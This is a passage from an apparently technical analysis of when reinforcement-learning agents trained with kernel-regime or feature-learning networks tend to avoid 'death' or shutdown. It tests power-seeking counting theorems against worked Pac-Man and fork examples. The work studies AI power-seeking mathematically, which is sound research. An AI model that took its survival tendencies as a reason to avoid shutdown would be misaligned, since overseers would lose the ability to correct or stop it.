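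The symmetry condition is sufficient but not necessary. With full coverage and enough training, K cancels and the values on the data have all the symmetries of the dynamics, however uneven the kernel is. Even if M is not symmetric, the choice depends only on the sign of d·r. Let d = d₀ + e, where d₀ is the decision vector of a symmetric network and e is the error. The error changes d·r by at most the sum of its absolute entries times the largest absolute reward, and permuting the rewards does not change that bound. The choice stays the same for every arrangement where the magnitude of d₀·r exceeds this bound. For example, suppose that early in training, with a diagonal kernel, death's kernel value with itself is 10% larger than the others'. The error in d·r is then at most 1, a tenth of the largest reward, while any two rewards in the orbit of 10, 5 and 0 differ by at least 5, so all six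 choices stay the same.

The dynamics are rarely exactly symmetric either. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, give the example of a robot that can move safely in one direction but hits an obstacle when the movement is rotated by 90 degrees. They average the environment over the relabellings to obtain a symmetric version, and bound the difference in optimal values between the two by 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step error. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, a 1% difference in next-state probabilities gives a one-step error of up to 0.18, so the optimal values may differ by up to 1.8, and the gap between two actions could shift by twice that. If two actions have similar values, an obstacle may therefore break the symmetry of the agent's choices even far from the obstacle.

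### Reversing the choice for every reward vector

Simple retargetability requires more than a symmetric map, because a single permutation has to work for every reward vector. An exact criterion exists for two actions with linear values.

Suppose a permutation matrix G does this for two actions, so that d·(Gr) is negative whenever d·r is positive. Since d·(Gr) = (Gᵀd)·r, the region where d·r is positive must lie inside the region where (Gᵀd)·r is negative. Each region is half of the space of reward vectors, with a boundary through the origin. One such half-space can contain another only if they are the same, so Gᵀd must be a negative multiple of d. Permuting a vector does not change its length, which leaves only

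Gᵀd = −d

A permutation of the rewards can reverse the choice for every reward only if the entries of d are symmetric about zero, so that a weight of +5, for example, is matched by a weight of −5. If the agent at the fork stayed in R₁ forever instead of moving on to R₂, the decision vector would be (9, −9), and swapping the two rewards would always reverse the choice. The actual vector, (9, −0.9, −8.1), is not symmetric about zero, so no permutation reverses the choice for every reward, even though the values are exact. An uneven kernel violates the condition even more easily. With ten transitions, the entries must satisfy five exact equations, and a generic kernel satisfies none.

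When the criterion holds, the permutation maps every reward vector that favours the first action to one that favours the second, and its inverse does the reverse. Apart from ties, half the reward vectors in each orbit therefore favour the first action and half favour the second.

A choice between two fixed linear options can't produce a tendency towards one action across all real reward vectors. Replacing r with −r reverses the sign of d·r, so if the orbit of r mostly favours the second action, the orbit of −r mostly favours the first. If at least half of every orbit favours the second action, then every orbit must split evenly. A consistent tendency therefore requires a restriction on the rewards, or a side whose value is the best of several options.

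*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses both. In its setting, an agent in a new situation can shut down or move on to states that it can revisit indefinitely, and all rewards are non-negative. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If its expected discounted number of visits to one of the other states is N, the decision vector for comparing shutdown with that state is proportional to (1, −N). When shutdown has the higher value, its reward is more than N times the other reward. If N is greater than 1, swapping the two rewards then gives the other state the higher value. For a state that the agent never leaves, N is 10 at γ = 0.9.

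The vector (1, −10) is not symmetric about zero, and the swap works only because rewards cannot be negative. If shutdown has a reward of −5 and the other state has a reward of −1, shutdown has the higher value, −5 against −10. After the swap, shutdown still has the higher value, −1 against −50. The agent prefers shutdown in both cases because continuing multiplies the negative reward by ten.

Adding a constant to every reward changes d·r by that constant times the sum of the entries of d, so the zero point of the reward can matter only when that sum is nonzero. For exact values in an environment that never ends, each row of M sums to 1/(1 − γ), so the entries of d sum to zero and the constant has no effect. If one action ends the episode, the entries of d generally don't sum to zero, and whether the agent favours survival can depend on whether rewards are mostly positive. A kernel can make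 the constant matter even if no episode ends, because the rows of M need not have equal sums before convergence or outside the data.

A single permutation is easier to find when there are several rival actions, because it only has to reverse the decision vector between death and any one of them. In Pac-Man, swapping death with the cherry does this.

### Why the counting argument can survive

The counting theorem allows a different permutation for each orbit of rewards. The designer can also exclude orbits in which no permutation changes the chosen action.

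In the fork, the number of arrangements that favour left depends on the reward values, even though the decision vector d stays the same. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, swapping L with R₂ turns all three arrangements that favour left into the three that favour right, while swapping L with R₁ changes the action in only one of them. With rewards of 10, 0.5 and 0, left wins only two of the six arrangements. Either swap turns both into arrangements that favour right, and the two swaps together produce all four of those. With rewards of 10, 9.5 and 0, left wins four. No permutation of d equals −d.

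Turner and Tadepalli also prove a version of the theorem that applies directly to M. It covers any decision that depends only on the inner products of r with a set of option vectors. Their main application uses vectors of discounted visits to each state, but they note that the proof works for any real vectors. The rows of M therefore qualify, even when a kernel gives them negative entries.

The condition is that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. For each copy there must be a permutation, such as a swap, that is its own inverse. It has to turn the smaller set's rows into that copy, leave the other copies in place, and map the full set of options to itself. For the one-hot network with three outcomes that end the episode, the rows have the form

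death: (p, q, q)  cherry: (q, p, q)  apple: (q, q, p)

Swapping the first two entries turns the death row into the cherry row and leaves the apple row unchanged. Swapping the first and third turns the death row into the apple row and leaves the cherry row unchanged. So at any training time, at least twice as many permutations of the reward lead to a fruit as to death. This guarantee covers a greedy agent, an agent that chooses at random with a preference for higher values, and one that accepts any option above a threshold.

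### Three outcomes under different kernels

If the rows are not permuted copies of each other, the theorem gives no guarantee, and we have to count. Call the outcomes a (death), b (the cherry) and c (the apple). Each ends the episode, so the transition matrix is zero and the average values after training time t are

V(t) = [I − exp(−tK)] r

The agent chooses the outcome with the highest value. The table counts its choices over the six arrangements of the rewards. The kernel value is 1 between an outcome and itself and 0 between different outcomes, unless the table gives another value.

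| Kernel and data | Rewards | Stage of training | Death | Cherry | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible kernel, all outcomes visited | 10, 5, 0 | End | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-hot inputs, all visited | 10, 5, 0 | Any time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| K(a, a) = 3 | 10, 5, 0 | Until t ≈ 0.48 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| K(a, a) = 3 | 10, 1, 0 | Any time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apple unvisited, K(c, a) = 0.6, K(c, b) = 0.2 | 10, 5, 0 | End | 3 | 3 | 0 |
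| K(b, c) = 0.8 | 10, 9, 8 | Until t ≈ 1.77 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| K(a, b) = 0.8 | 10, 9, 8 | Until t ≈ 1.77 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the first row, the learned values equal the rewards, so the agent chooses whichever outcome has the reward of 10. With one-hot inputs, the difference between any two values is a positive multiple of the difference between their rewards, so the agent chooses the outcome with the highest reward from the start of training.

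If the diagonal entry K(a, a) is 3, the network learns the value of death three times as fast as the values of cherries and apples. In a network of rectified linear units without biases, an input's kernel value with itself grows with the square of the input's length, so an input for death about 1.7 times as long as the others would have this effect. The same happens if the three inputs are alike but the data contain three times as many deaths as cherries or apples, as they might if a beginner at Pac-Man generated them.

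The values are then

V(a) = (1 − e^(−3t)) r(a),  V(b) = (1 − e^(−t)) r(b)

with the same formula for c as for b. The ratio of the two factors is 1 + q + q², where q = e^(−t). It starts at 3 and falls towards 1. Death wins with a reward of 5 against a 10 as long as the ratio exceeds 2, which requires q to be above 0.618, or t below 0.48. Until then, death wins whenever its reward is 10 or 5, which is four arrangements out of six.

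The counting theorem still applies to this case, but in the opposite direction. Swapping death's reward with the cherry's turns the two arrangements that favour a fruit into two that favour death, and swapping it with the apple's turns them into the other two that favour death. The process is therefore retargetable from the fruits to death via two permutations, although the fruits are the larger set. With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the reversal disappears because three times 1 is less than 10.

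If the data contain no apples, kernel regression predicts the apple's value as 0.6 r(death) + 0.2 r(cherry), which doesn't depend on the apple's own reward. With rewards of 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, the values are 10, 5 and 7. If the rewards are instead 5, 0 and 10, in the same order, the values are 5, 0 and 3, and the agent still chooses death. Because the two weights add up to less than 1 and none of these rewards is negative, the apple's value is always lower than the higher of the other two. The agent therefore chooses death in three of the six permutations and the cherry in the other three.

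Swapping the rewards of death and the cherry still retargets the agent, but swapping those of death and the apple does not always. The ratio guaranteed by the theorem falls from 2 to 1. It depends on how many outcomes the agent has tried, not how many are available. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar point about Montezuma's Revenge, where an algorithm that never leaves the first room cannot be retargeted to outcomes beyond it.

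Adding a constant to every reward can also change the chosen action. Subtracting 50 from each reward leaves the best outcome unchanged, but the apple then has the highest estimated value in all six permutations. For example, if death has a reward of −40 and the cherry −45, the apple's estimated value is −33, because the estimate for an unfamiliar input stays closer to zero.

Krakovna and Kramar reach a different conclusion about unvisited states because they permute the rewards of the goal that the agent learns. They assume that this goal is a reward function drawn at random from all those that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Permuting its rewards for unvisited states leaves that behaviour unchanged, so they apply the counting theorem to those states and conclude that most such goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. In the kernel regime there is no random draw over unvisited states,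 because the kernel and the observed rewards determine every value, averaged over initialisations. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among their simplifying assumptions, and it fails for a wide value network.

**Similar fruits.** An uneven kernel can also strengthen the tendency to survive. Suppose the cherry and the apple look alike, with a kernel value of 0.8 between them, and the rewards are 10, 9 and 8. Early in training the values are proportional to

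V(a) = r(a),  V(b) = r(b) + 0.8 r(c),  V(c) = r(c) + 0.8 r(b)

If death has a reward of 10, the cherry 9 and the other fruit 8, the cherry's value is 9 + 0.8 × 8 = 15.4, so death is not chosen. It is not chosen in the other five arrangements either, because each fruit's reward also raises the estimate for the other fruit, while neither raises the estimate for death. At the start of training, any kernel value above 0.125 between the fruits is enough to rule out death in all six arrangements. As training continues, the estimates for the fruits level off near their own rewards, and from t ≈ 1.77 death is chosen whenever its reward is 10.

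The effect requires both fruits to have substantial rewards. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, death is chosen in two of the six permutations throughout training, because when death has the 10, the fruits have only 5 between them. The effect also depends on which outcomes resemble each other. If death, rather than the apple, looks like the cherry, then death's and the cherry's rewards raise each other's learned values, and the apple is never chosen early in training. Death is then chosen in three of the six permutations, compared with none when the fruits look alike.

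## What happens when the policy is learned along with the values?

When every outcome in Pac-Man ends the episode, the agent has nothing left to decide after its first move. In most tasks, the value of an action also depends on what the agent does later, and the agent learns that behaviour from the same rewards. The reward then affects the values both directly, through r, and indirectly, by changing the policy and therefore the map M.

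### Choosing the best action breaks additivity

Suppose an agent can pick one of two outcomes and receives that outcome's reward. With rewards (1, 0), it picks the first outcome, and the optimal value is 1. With rewards (0, 1), it picks the second, and the optimal value is again 1. The two reward vectors sum to (1, 1), but the optimal value is then 1, not 2, because the agent can collect only one of the rewards. A fixed policy that picks each outcome half the time would have values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the same three reward vectors, so its values do add.

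In general, let F(s) be the set of vectors of expected discounted visits from state s, one for each policy. The optimal value is

V*(s) = max f · r, over all f in F(s)

Each policy's visit vector f gives a value that is linear in the reward, and the optimal value is the largest of these values. Only finitely many policies need to be compared, because *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the visit vectors of all policies form the convex hull of those of the deterministic policies, and a linear function on such a set has its maximum at a corner. The optimal value is therefore piecewise linear in the reward, with kinks where the optimal policy changes.

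Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that scaling the rewards by a positive constant scales the optimal value by the same constant, and that the optimal value for r₁ + r₂ is at most the sum of the optimal values for r₁ and r₂. Together these properties make the optimal value convex in the reward. (The thesis prints "concave", but its inequality gives convexity.) *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead proves convexity using repeated Bellman updates that use the best action.

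Convexity matters for the counting argument. Suppose going left in Pac-Man leads to death, and going right leads to a junction where the agent takes the cherry or the apple, all after the same number of steps. Let the rewards be 10, 6 and 0 in some order. If the agent's policy at the junction is to take each fruit half the time, going right is worth the average of the two fruit rewards, and the agent goes left in four of the six arrangements. Once it has learned to take the better fruit, going right is worth the higher of the two rewards, which is a convex function of them, and the agent goes right in four of the six. This second count is the same for any three different rewards, including negative ones. A comparison of two fixed linear values can't favor going right this consistently, so here the tendency to survive comes from learning the policy at the junction.

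### The rewards that keep one policy optimal

Ng and Russell described the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2000. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring rewards from observed behaviour. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Call the policy's action in every state a₁, and let P₁ be the transition matrix under it. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every state i and every other action a,

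[P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)] (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

where P₁(i) and Pₐ(i) are the next-state probabilities from state i under the two actions. Apart from a factor of γ, the vector multiplying r is the decision vector for a₁ against a, for an agent that takes a₁ ever after. Each inequality allows half of reward space, and the rewards that satisfy all of them form a convex cone. If two reward vectors lie in the cone, so do their sum and all their positive multiples. Within one cone the optimal values add up, because the same policy is optimal throughout.

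For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and an agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other, with γ = 0.9. The optimal value of A is r(A) + 9 max(r(A), r(B)). If r(A) is higher, the agent should stay in A and switch out of B, and if r(B) is higher, it should do the reverse. The cones of these two policies are the half-planes on either side of the line r(A) = r(B). The policies "always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only on that line.

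Komanduru and Honorio point out that policies of this last kind are never strictly optimal, and that a small error in the estimated transitions can change which rewards, if any, make them optimal. They also list a case in which no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal, but it can't arise in their setting because a constant reward satisfies every inequality with equality.

The boundaries of the cones also move when the transitions come from data. If every estimated probability is within ε of the truth and no action has more than d possible next states, Komanduru and Honorio bound the error in each entry of the boundary vectors by

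2ε [(d − 1)γ + 1] / (1 − γ)²

For d = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 380ε. The boundary vector in the example is (1, −1), so the bound allows errors of 0.001 in the probabilities to shift its entries by up to 0.38.

### Greedy values from a kernel

In Q-learning, the next actions in X′ are those with the highest estimates, so each greedy policy has its own map M. A policy is a solution if it is greedy with respect to the values its map produces.

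Full coverage now requires the data to contain every available action in every next state. If they do, the kernel cancels as before, and the learned values on the data are the optimal values for the observed transitions. The cones and the convexity still apply. At a state outside the data, the learned value is a weighted sum of these optimal values. It is still piecewise linear in the reward, but it may not be convex, because a negative regression weight turns a convex function into a concave one.

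Without full coverage, the cones can overlap or leave gaps. Take the earlier example of a single transition from x, with reward r, to a state missing from the data. Suppose the agent has two actions in that state, and their kernel values with x are k and 0. If x has kernel value 1 with itself and the network starts at zero, the solution must satisfy

Q(x) = r + 0.9 max(k Q(x), 0)

| k | Solution for r = 1 | Solution for r = −1 |
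|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.57 | −1 |
| 1.2 | None | −1 or 12.5 |

For k = 0.8, a positive reward gives the action that resembles x a positive estimate, which raises the target. If the reward is negative, that estimate is negative too, so the target uses the other action, whose estimate is 0. For k = 1.2 and r = 1, training raises Q(x) without limit. With r = −1, Q(x) settles at −1 if it starts from zero, but grows without limit if it starts above 12.5.

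*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) analyzes Q-learning with fixed features, where each averaged update multiplies the error by a matrix determined by the greedy actions. Lee and Lim prove that training converges to a unique solution if the joint spectral radius of these matrices, which is the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of them can produce, is below 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because actual training produces only some of the possible sequences.

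The matrices contain no rewards, so one check covers every permutation of the reward. In the one-transition example, they are the numbers 1 − α(1 − 0.9k) and 1 − α, where α is a small learning rate. Both are below 1 for k = 0.8, but the first is above 1 for k = 1.2.

### Deep Q-learning with a frozen target

For very wide networks in a deterministic environment, St-Arnaud and colleagues derived a closed form for deep Q-learning, which trains on a series of mini-batches with a target network. Let X_b be the state-action pairs in batch b, r_b their rewards, and Q̂ the frozen target network. During training on the batch, the estimate at any pair x changes at the rate

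dQ(x)/dt = Θ(x, X_b) [y_b − Q(X_b)],  where y_b = r_b + γ Q̂(X′_b)

X′_b lists the next pairs with the highest values under Q̂. Since Q̂ is frozen, the greedy choice can't change while the network trains on the batch. The targets y_b are then constants, and the equation is the one for ordinary regression. If the network has values Q_b at the start of the batch and trains on it for a time τ, the result is

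Q(x) = Q_b(x) + Θ(x, X_b) Θ(X_b, X_b)⁻¹ [I − exp(−τ Θ(X_b, X_b))] [y_b − Q_b(X_b)]

The next batch starts from these values, so the order of the batches affects the outcome even though the kernel is constant.

The rewards enter this formula through r_b and through Q_b and Q̂, which depend on the rewards in earlier batches. The network's initial values do not depend on the rewards. As long as the greedy choices stay the same, each batch combines functions that are affine in the reward into another affine function. By induction, the values are affine in the reward after any number of batches.

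*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) derives the corresponding result for one fully fitted round with linear features, where the update is affine in the parameters once the greedy policy is fixed. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a related result for tables. The learning dynamics stay the same until the greedy policy changes, and the value functions with a given greedy policy form a convex set. In the wide network, the reward vectors that lead to a given history of greedy choices form a region bounded by linear inequalities. For a single network, the random initial values add constants to these inequalities, so the region need not be a cone.

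The kernel can move the boundaries between regions. Suppose a start x leads, without reward, to a junction where the agent chooses death or the cherry, and either ends the episode. As in one of the earlier examples, death has kernel value 3 with itself, the other pairs have 1, and different pairs have 0. A network that starts at zero trains on the two outcomes for 0.4 units of time. It then refreshes its target and trains on x to convergence. The results are

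Q(death) = 0.70 r(death),  Q(cherry) = 0.33 r(cherry)

Q(x) = max(0.63 r(death), 0.30 r(cherry))

The exact value of x is 0.9 times the higher reward. With a reward of 5 for death and 10 for the cherry, the network's target still uses death, so the network learns a value of 3.1 instead of 9, and a small change in the cherry's reward has no effect on Q(x). For positive rewards, the greedy choice switches to the cherry only when its reward is 2.1 times death's. Training longer on the two outcomes before refreshing the target moves this boundary closer to equal rewards.

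At such a boundary Q(x) has a kink but no jump, because the two actions have equal values under the network that chooses between them. Double Q-learning, a common variant, can produce a jump because the current network chooses the next action and the frozen one evaluates it. If two actions are tied in the current network but have values of 3 and 5 in the frozen one, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can move the target by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The greedy choice can also change in the middle of a batch.

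### Policies that change gradually

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions instead of always taking the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used example, limits how far each update moves the policy. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling Complexity of TD and PPO in RKHS*, analysed a PPO-style method that estimates values by kernel TD learning. For a fixed policy, their value estimate has the same form as the earlier formula with a ridge penalty, so it is linear in the rewards.

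The policy update maximises the estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the old policy. If f is the estimated value and η is now the step size of the policy update, the new policy is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp(η f(s, a))

Each update therefore adds a multiple of the estimated value to the logarithm of the policy, plus a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. That term cancels for two actions in the same state, so one update changes the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (the log-odds) by η d·r, where d is their decision vector. This change is linear in the reward r.

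The next evaluation uses the new policy, and there the linearity ends. Suppose x leads to a junction with two outcomes, the agent initially takes each half the time, η is 1 and the value estimates are exact. The value of x is then:

| Rewards of the two outcomes | Before any update | After one update | Under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
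| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (2, 0) | 0.9 | 1.59 | 1.8 |

Before the policy update, the values are linear in the rewards. Adding two reward functions adds their values, and doubling the rewards doubles the values. Neither holds after the update, because the policy now depends on the rewards, so doubling them also makes the agent more likely to choose the better outcome. Optimal values do scale with the rewards, but they don't add up. They also have a kink where the best choice changes, while the values under the softer updated policy change smoothly.

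A rearranged reward must also overcome the policy's existing preference. If an agent starts out nine times as likely to choose death as the cherry, the log-odds favour death by 2.2, and the updates must shift them by more than that to make the cherry the likelier choice. Whether they can depends on the step sizes. If the step at round k is 1/√k, the sum of the steps grows without limit, so a lasting difference in value eventually outweighs any initial preference. If the step is 1/k^1.5, the sum never exceeds about 2.6, so a constant difference of 0.5 in favour of the cherry can shift the log-odds by at most 1.3, which is less than the 2.2 required.

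Zou and colleagues tested such schedules on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link pendulum. The agents reached optimal performance with steps of 1/√k, although their performance on the pendulum task later declined. Learning stagnated with steps of 1/k^1.5 and diverged with the larger steps of 1/k^0.2. The experiments used finite networks that learned the policy and the values jointly, so the results are evidence about step sizes rather than about the kernel formula.

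They also proved that with steps of 1/√k, the gap between the best policy found in k rounds and the optimal one shrinks as 1/√k, provided each round uses enough data. For the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network with d inputs, the number of samples the theorem requires grows as kᵈ, so with four inputs, doubling the number of rounds multiplies it by 16. The number grows even faster as the policy becomes nearly deterministic.

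### When the reward changes the data

In the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, the agent collects new data with its current policy in every round. The reward changes the policy, the policy changes which transitions the agent observes, and those transitions determine the rows and columns of the matrices in M. M therefore depends on the reward, which introduces nonlinearity even if the formula for M is exact for every dataset.

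A choice between two actions, a and b, each of which ends the episode, shows how large the effect can be. Let the kernel value be 1 for a with itself, 4 for b with itself and 1.8 between them. The agent tries a first, then always takes the action with the higher estimate. It keeps all its data and trains to convergence each time. After training on the reward of a, its first estimate for b is 1.8 times that reward, ignoring the offset from the initial weights.

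| Reward of a | Reward of b | Estimate for b after trying a | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.8 | a |
| 1 | −1 | 1.8 | a |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | b |
| 4 | 2 | 7.2 | a |

In the first row, the bad result from a makes b look even worse, so the agent never tries b and never observes its reward of 1. In the second row, the agent tries b, gets a reward of −1 and goes back to a. Swapping the rewards therefore doesn't change the final choice, although with data on both actions the agent would choose correctly in either case. Adding 3 to both rewards gives the last two rows, where the agent always tries b and swapping the rewards does change the final choice.

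The learned values can also jump. Suppose the reward for b is 1. If the reward for a is slightly below zero, the agent never tries b and estimates its value at almost 0, but if the reward for a is slightly above zero, the agent tries b and learns that its value is 1. The closed form of St-Arnaud and colleagues takes the batches as given, so it doesn't include this effect. When an agent collects its own data greedily in a deterministic environment, the values are still affine in the reward as long as the agent's choices stay the same. When a change in the reward changes a choice, the later batches change and the values may jump.

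Many agents use ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action with a small probability ε. The agent in the table would then eventually try b. But exploration may not be enough when the features are too few to represent the values. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, describe agents that oscillate between policies or settle on different policies in different runs, possibly including the worst one.

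Both problems can occur with two actions and a single weight w. Let the estimated rewards be w for a and 2w for b, and suppose the agent trains on recent data, nearly all of it from its current greedy action. If the reward is 1 for a and −1 for b, a positive w makes b greedy, and training then moves w towards −0.5. Once w is negative, a is greedy, and training moves w back towards 1, so the agent never settles. If the rewards are swapped, an agent that starts with a positive w settles near 0.5 and chooses b, while one that starts with a negative w settles near −1 and chooses a, the worse action. With an invertible kernel, an agent that keeps data on both actions and trains to convergence avoids both problems, because it learns each reward exactly.

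*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) shows that the number of solutions can depend on ε. In one example, raising ε creates a solution with an optimal policy, but Q-learning can't converge to it.

The earlier symmetry argument does not need linearity, so it extends to learned policies if the agent's initial behaviour has the same symmetry as the dynamics, the kernel and the initial networks. Training on the rearranged rewards, including the policies and data it produces, is then a relabelled copy of training on the original ones, apart from the randomness of individual runs. The argument does not apply to swapping a and b in the table above, because their kernel values with themselves differ and the agent always tries a first. If each action instead has kernel value 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and the agent picks its first action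 at random, swapping rewards of −1 and 1 always changes the final choice. An agent that first tries the action with reward −1 estimates the other at −0.5 and switches to it, while one that first tries the action with reward 1 stays with it.

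## How do networks that learn features depart from the linear map?

The formula for M and the closed form for deep Q-learning both hold the kernel constant. In a network of finite width, the gradients ∇f(x) and the kernel change during training. This change, called feature learning, depends on the rewards even when the policy and data are fixed.

Write Θₜ for the kernel at time t and δₜ for the TD errors. The value after training is

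f(x) = f₀(x) + ∫ Θₜ(x, X) δₜ dt

When the kernel changes during training, Θ(x, X) can no longer be taken out of the integral and multiplied by the summed errors c. For any one reward vector r, we could still record the kernel's path and solve the learning equation along it, which would give an offset plus a matrix M(r) times r. But a different reward vector produces a different path, and so a different matrix. Additivity can therefore fail, meaning that the values for r₁ + r₂ need not equal the values for r₁ plus the values for r₂. The decision vector also depends on r, so a flat boundary may no longer separate the rewards that favour one action from those that favour the other.

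Even when a network learns features, its values on the data remain linear in the reward if the data have full coverage and training removes all the TD errors. The Bellman equations then determine those values, however the kernel changed during training. Departures from linearity can appear before training converges, at states outside the data, or when a next state is missing from the data.

### A kernel that grows with the reward

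The simplest model with this behaviour comes from Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. Their diagonal linear network computes f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, so it is linear in its input. Each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

All the weights start at the same size w₀, which makes the initial output zero. The kernel is

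K(x, x′) = 4 Σ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) xᵢ x′ᵢ

The tangent kernel starts at 8w₀² times the ordinary inner product. As a coefficient moves away from zero in either direction, uᵢ² + vᵢ² rises, so the network learns faster along that coordinate.

In an example with one state, input 1, no bootstrapping (γ = 0) and w₀ = 0.1, the kernel starts at 0.08 and reaches 4 by the time the learned value is 1. With a reward of 2, this happens at t = 0.66. With a reward of 1, the learned value at that time is only 0.12, so doubling the reward multiplies the value by about eight. If the kernel stayed fixed at 0.08, the values at that time would be 0.10 for a reward of 2 and 0.05 for a reward of 1.

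In this example both networks converge to the right value, so they differ only during training. When there are more input coordinates than data points, the changing kernel also affects the final function.

### How sparse solutions break additivity

Suppose there are two training inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with rewards r₁ and r₂, and γ is still 0. The network fits the data when β₁ + β₃ = r₁ and β₂ + β₃ = r₂. These equations leave β₃ free, and β₃ is the value at the unseen input (0, 0, 1).

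Woodworth and colleagues proved that the solution gradient flow selects depends on w₀. When w₀ is large, the network stays in the kernel regime and finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Minimising (r₁ − β₃)² + (r₂ − β₃)² + β₃² gives β₃ = (r₁ + r₂)/3, which is linear in the rewards. As w₀ approaches zero, the network instead finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse, with many coefficients equal to zero. The sum |r₁ − β₃| + |r₂ − β₃| + |β₃| is smallest when β₃ is the median of r₁, r₂ and 0. This median is not linear in the rewards, because it is 0 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 1 for their sum, (1, 1).

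For starting weights in between, Woodworth and colleagues showed that the network minimises

w₀² Σ q(βᵢ/w₀²),  where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q is close to z²/4, and for large z it grows only slightly faster than |z|. Woodworth and colleagues do not work this example, but their formula gives these values at the unseen input:

| Starting weight w₀ | Rewards (1, 0) | Rewards (0, 1) | Rewards (1, 1) | Failure of additivity |
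|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the value for (1, 1) minus the values for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

In effect, the sparse network learns the simplest explanation of the rewards. If only the first input is rewarded, the first coordinate alone explains the reward. If both inputs are rewarded equally, the coordinate they share explains both rewards, and the network predicts a reward for the unseen input too.

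This can change which action an agent prefers. Suppose it must choose between the unseen input and an alternative worth 0.5, and neither r₁ nor r₂ is negative. In the kernel regime it chooses the unseen input whenever r₁ + r₂ is above 1.5, so a reward of 2 at one training input is enough. In the sparse limit both rewards must exceed 0.5, so even a large reward at one input can't make up for a zero at the other.

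Only the ratio βᵢ/w₀² appears inside q, so multiplying all the rewards by 100 has the same effect on the shape of the solution as dividing w₀ by 10. At w₀ = 1, rewards of (1, 0) give a value of 0.33, but rewards of (100, 0) give 9.4 instead of the 33 that a linear map would give. A network can therefore be close to linear for small rewards and far from linear for large ones. The laziness threshold of Agazzi and Lu is consistent with this.

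The balance between layers matters as well as the starting size. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies the version of this network in which each coefficient is a product of weights from two layers. It identifies the quantity controlling the transition as the product of the two starting weights divided by 1 − s², where s is the difference between their sizes divided by their sum. For balanced layers, s is 0. If s is 0.99, the divisor is about 0.02, so a network with a small initial product can still behave like a kernel method.

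Woodworth and colleagues' general guarantee of coming close to the sparse limit requires exponentially small starting weights. For rewards of (1, 0), it requires w₀ of about 10⁻¹³ to bring the sum of absolute values within 10% of its minimum, although 0.1 is small enough in this example. They argue that the sparse regime is more relevant than the kernel regime to explaining the success of deep learning. If only k of d coefficients are nonzero, a sparse solution needs on the order of k log d samples to generalise well, while the kernel solution needs on the order of d. They also found qualitatively similar behaviour in deep networks of rectified linear units, for which no exact formula is available.

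### The same effect with bootstrapping

The theorem concerns regression, but under full coverage the result carries over to TD learning by a short derivation. Let c again be the TD errors summed over training. In the diagonal network, each coefficient is

βᵢ = 2w₀² sinh(4 (Xᵀc)ᵢ)

where X has one row for each training input. Whatever the errors did along the way, the final function depends only on the n numbers in c, and only one choice of c gives the exact values V on the data. TD learning therefore ends at the function that regression on V would have found.

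In the two-state chain, give A the input (1, 0, 1) and B the input (0, 1, 1). Training converges, because the relevant eigenvalues keep positive real parts whatever the weights, and with two states that is enough. The value at (0, 0, 1) is then (V(A) + V(B))/3 in the kernel regime and the median of V(A), V(B) and 0 in the sparse limit:

| Rewards in A and B | Exact V(A), V(B) | Unseen state, kernel regime | Unseen state, sparse limit |
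|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 9, 10 | 6.33 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | 10, 10 | 6.67 | 10 |

In the sparse limit, the first two values add up to 9 instead of 10. This error in additivity is smaller, relative to the values, than it was without bootstrapping, because V(A) and V(B) both depend mostly on the reward in B. They are therefore similar for most reward vectors, and the shared coordinate usually fits both.

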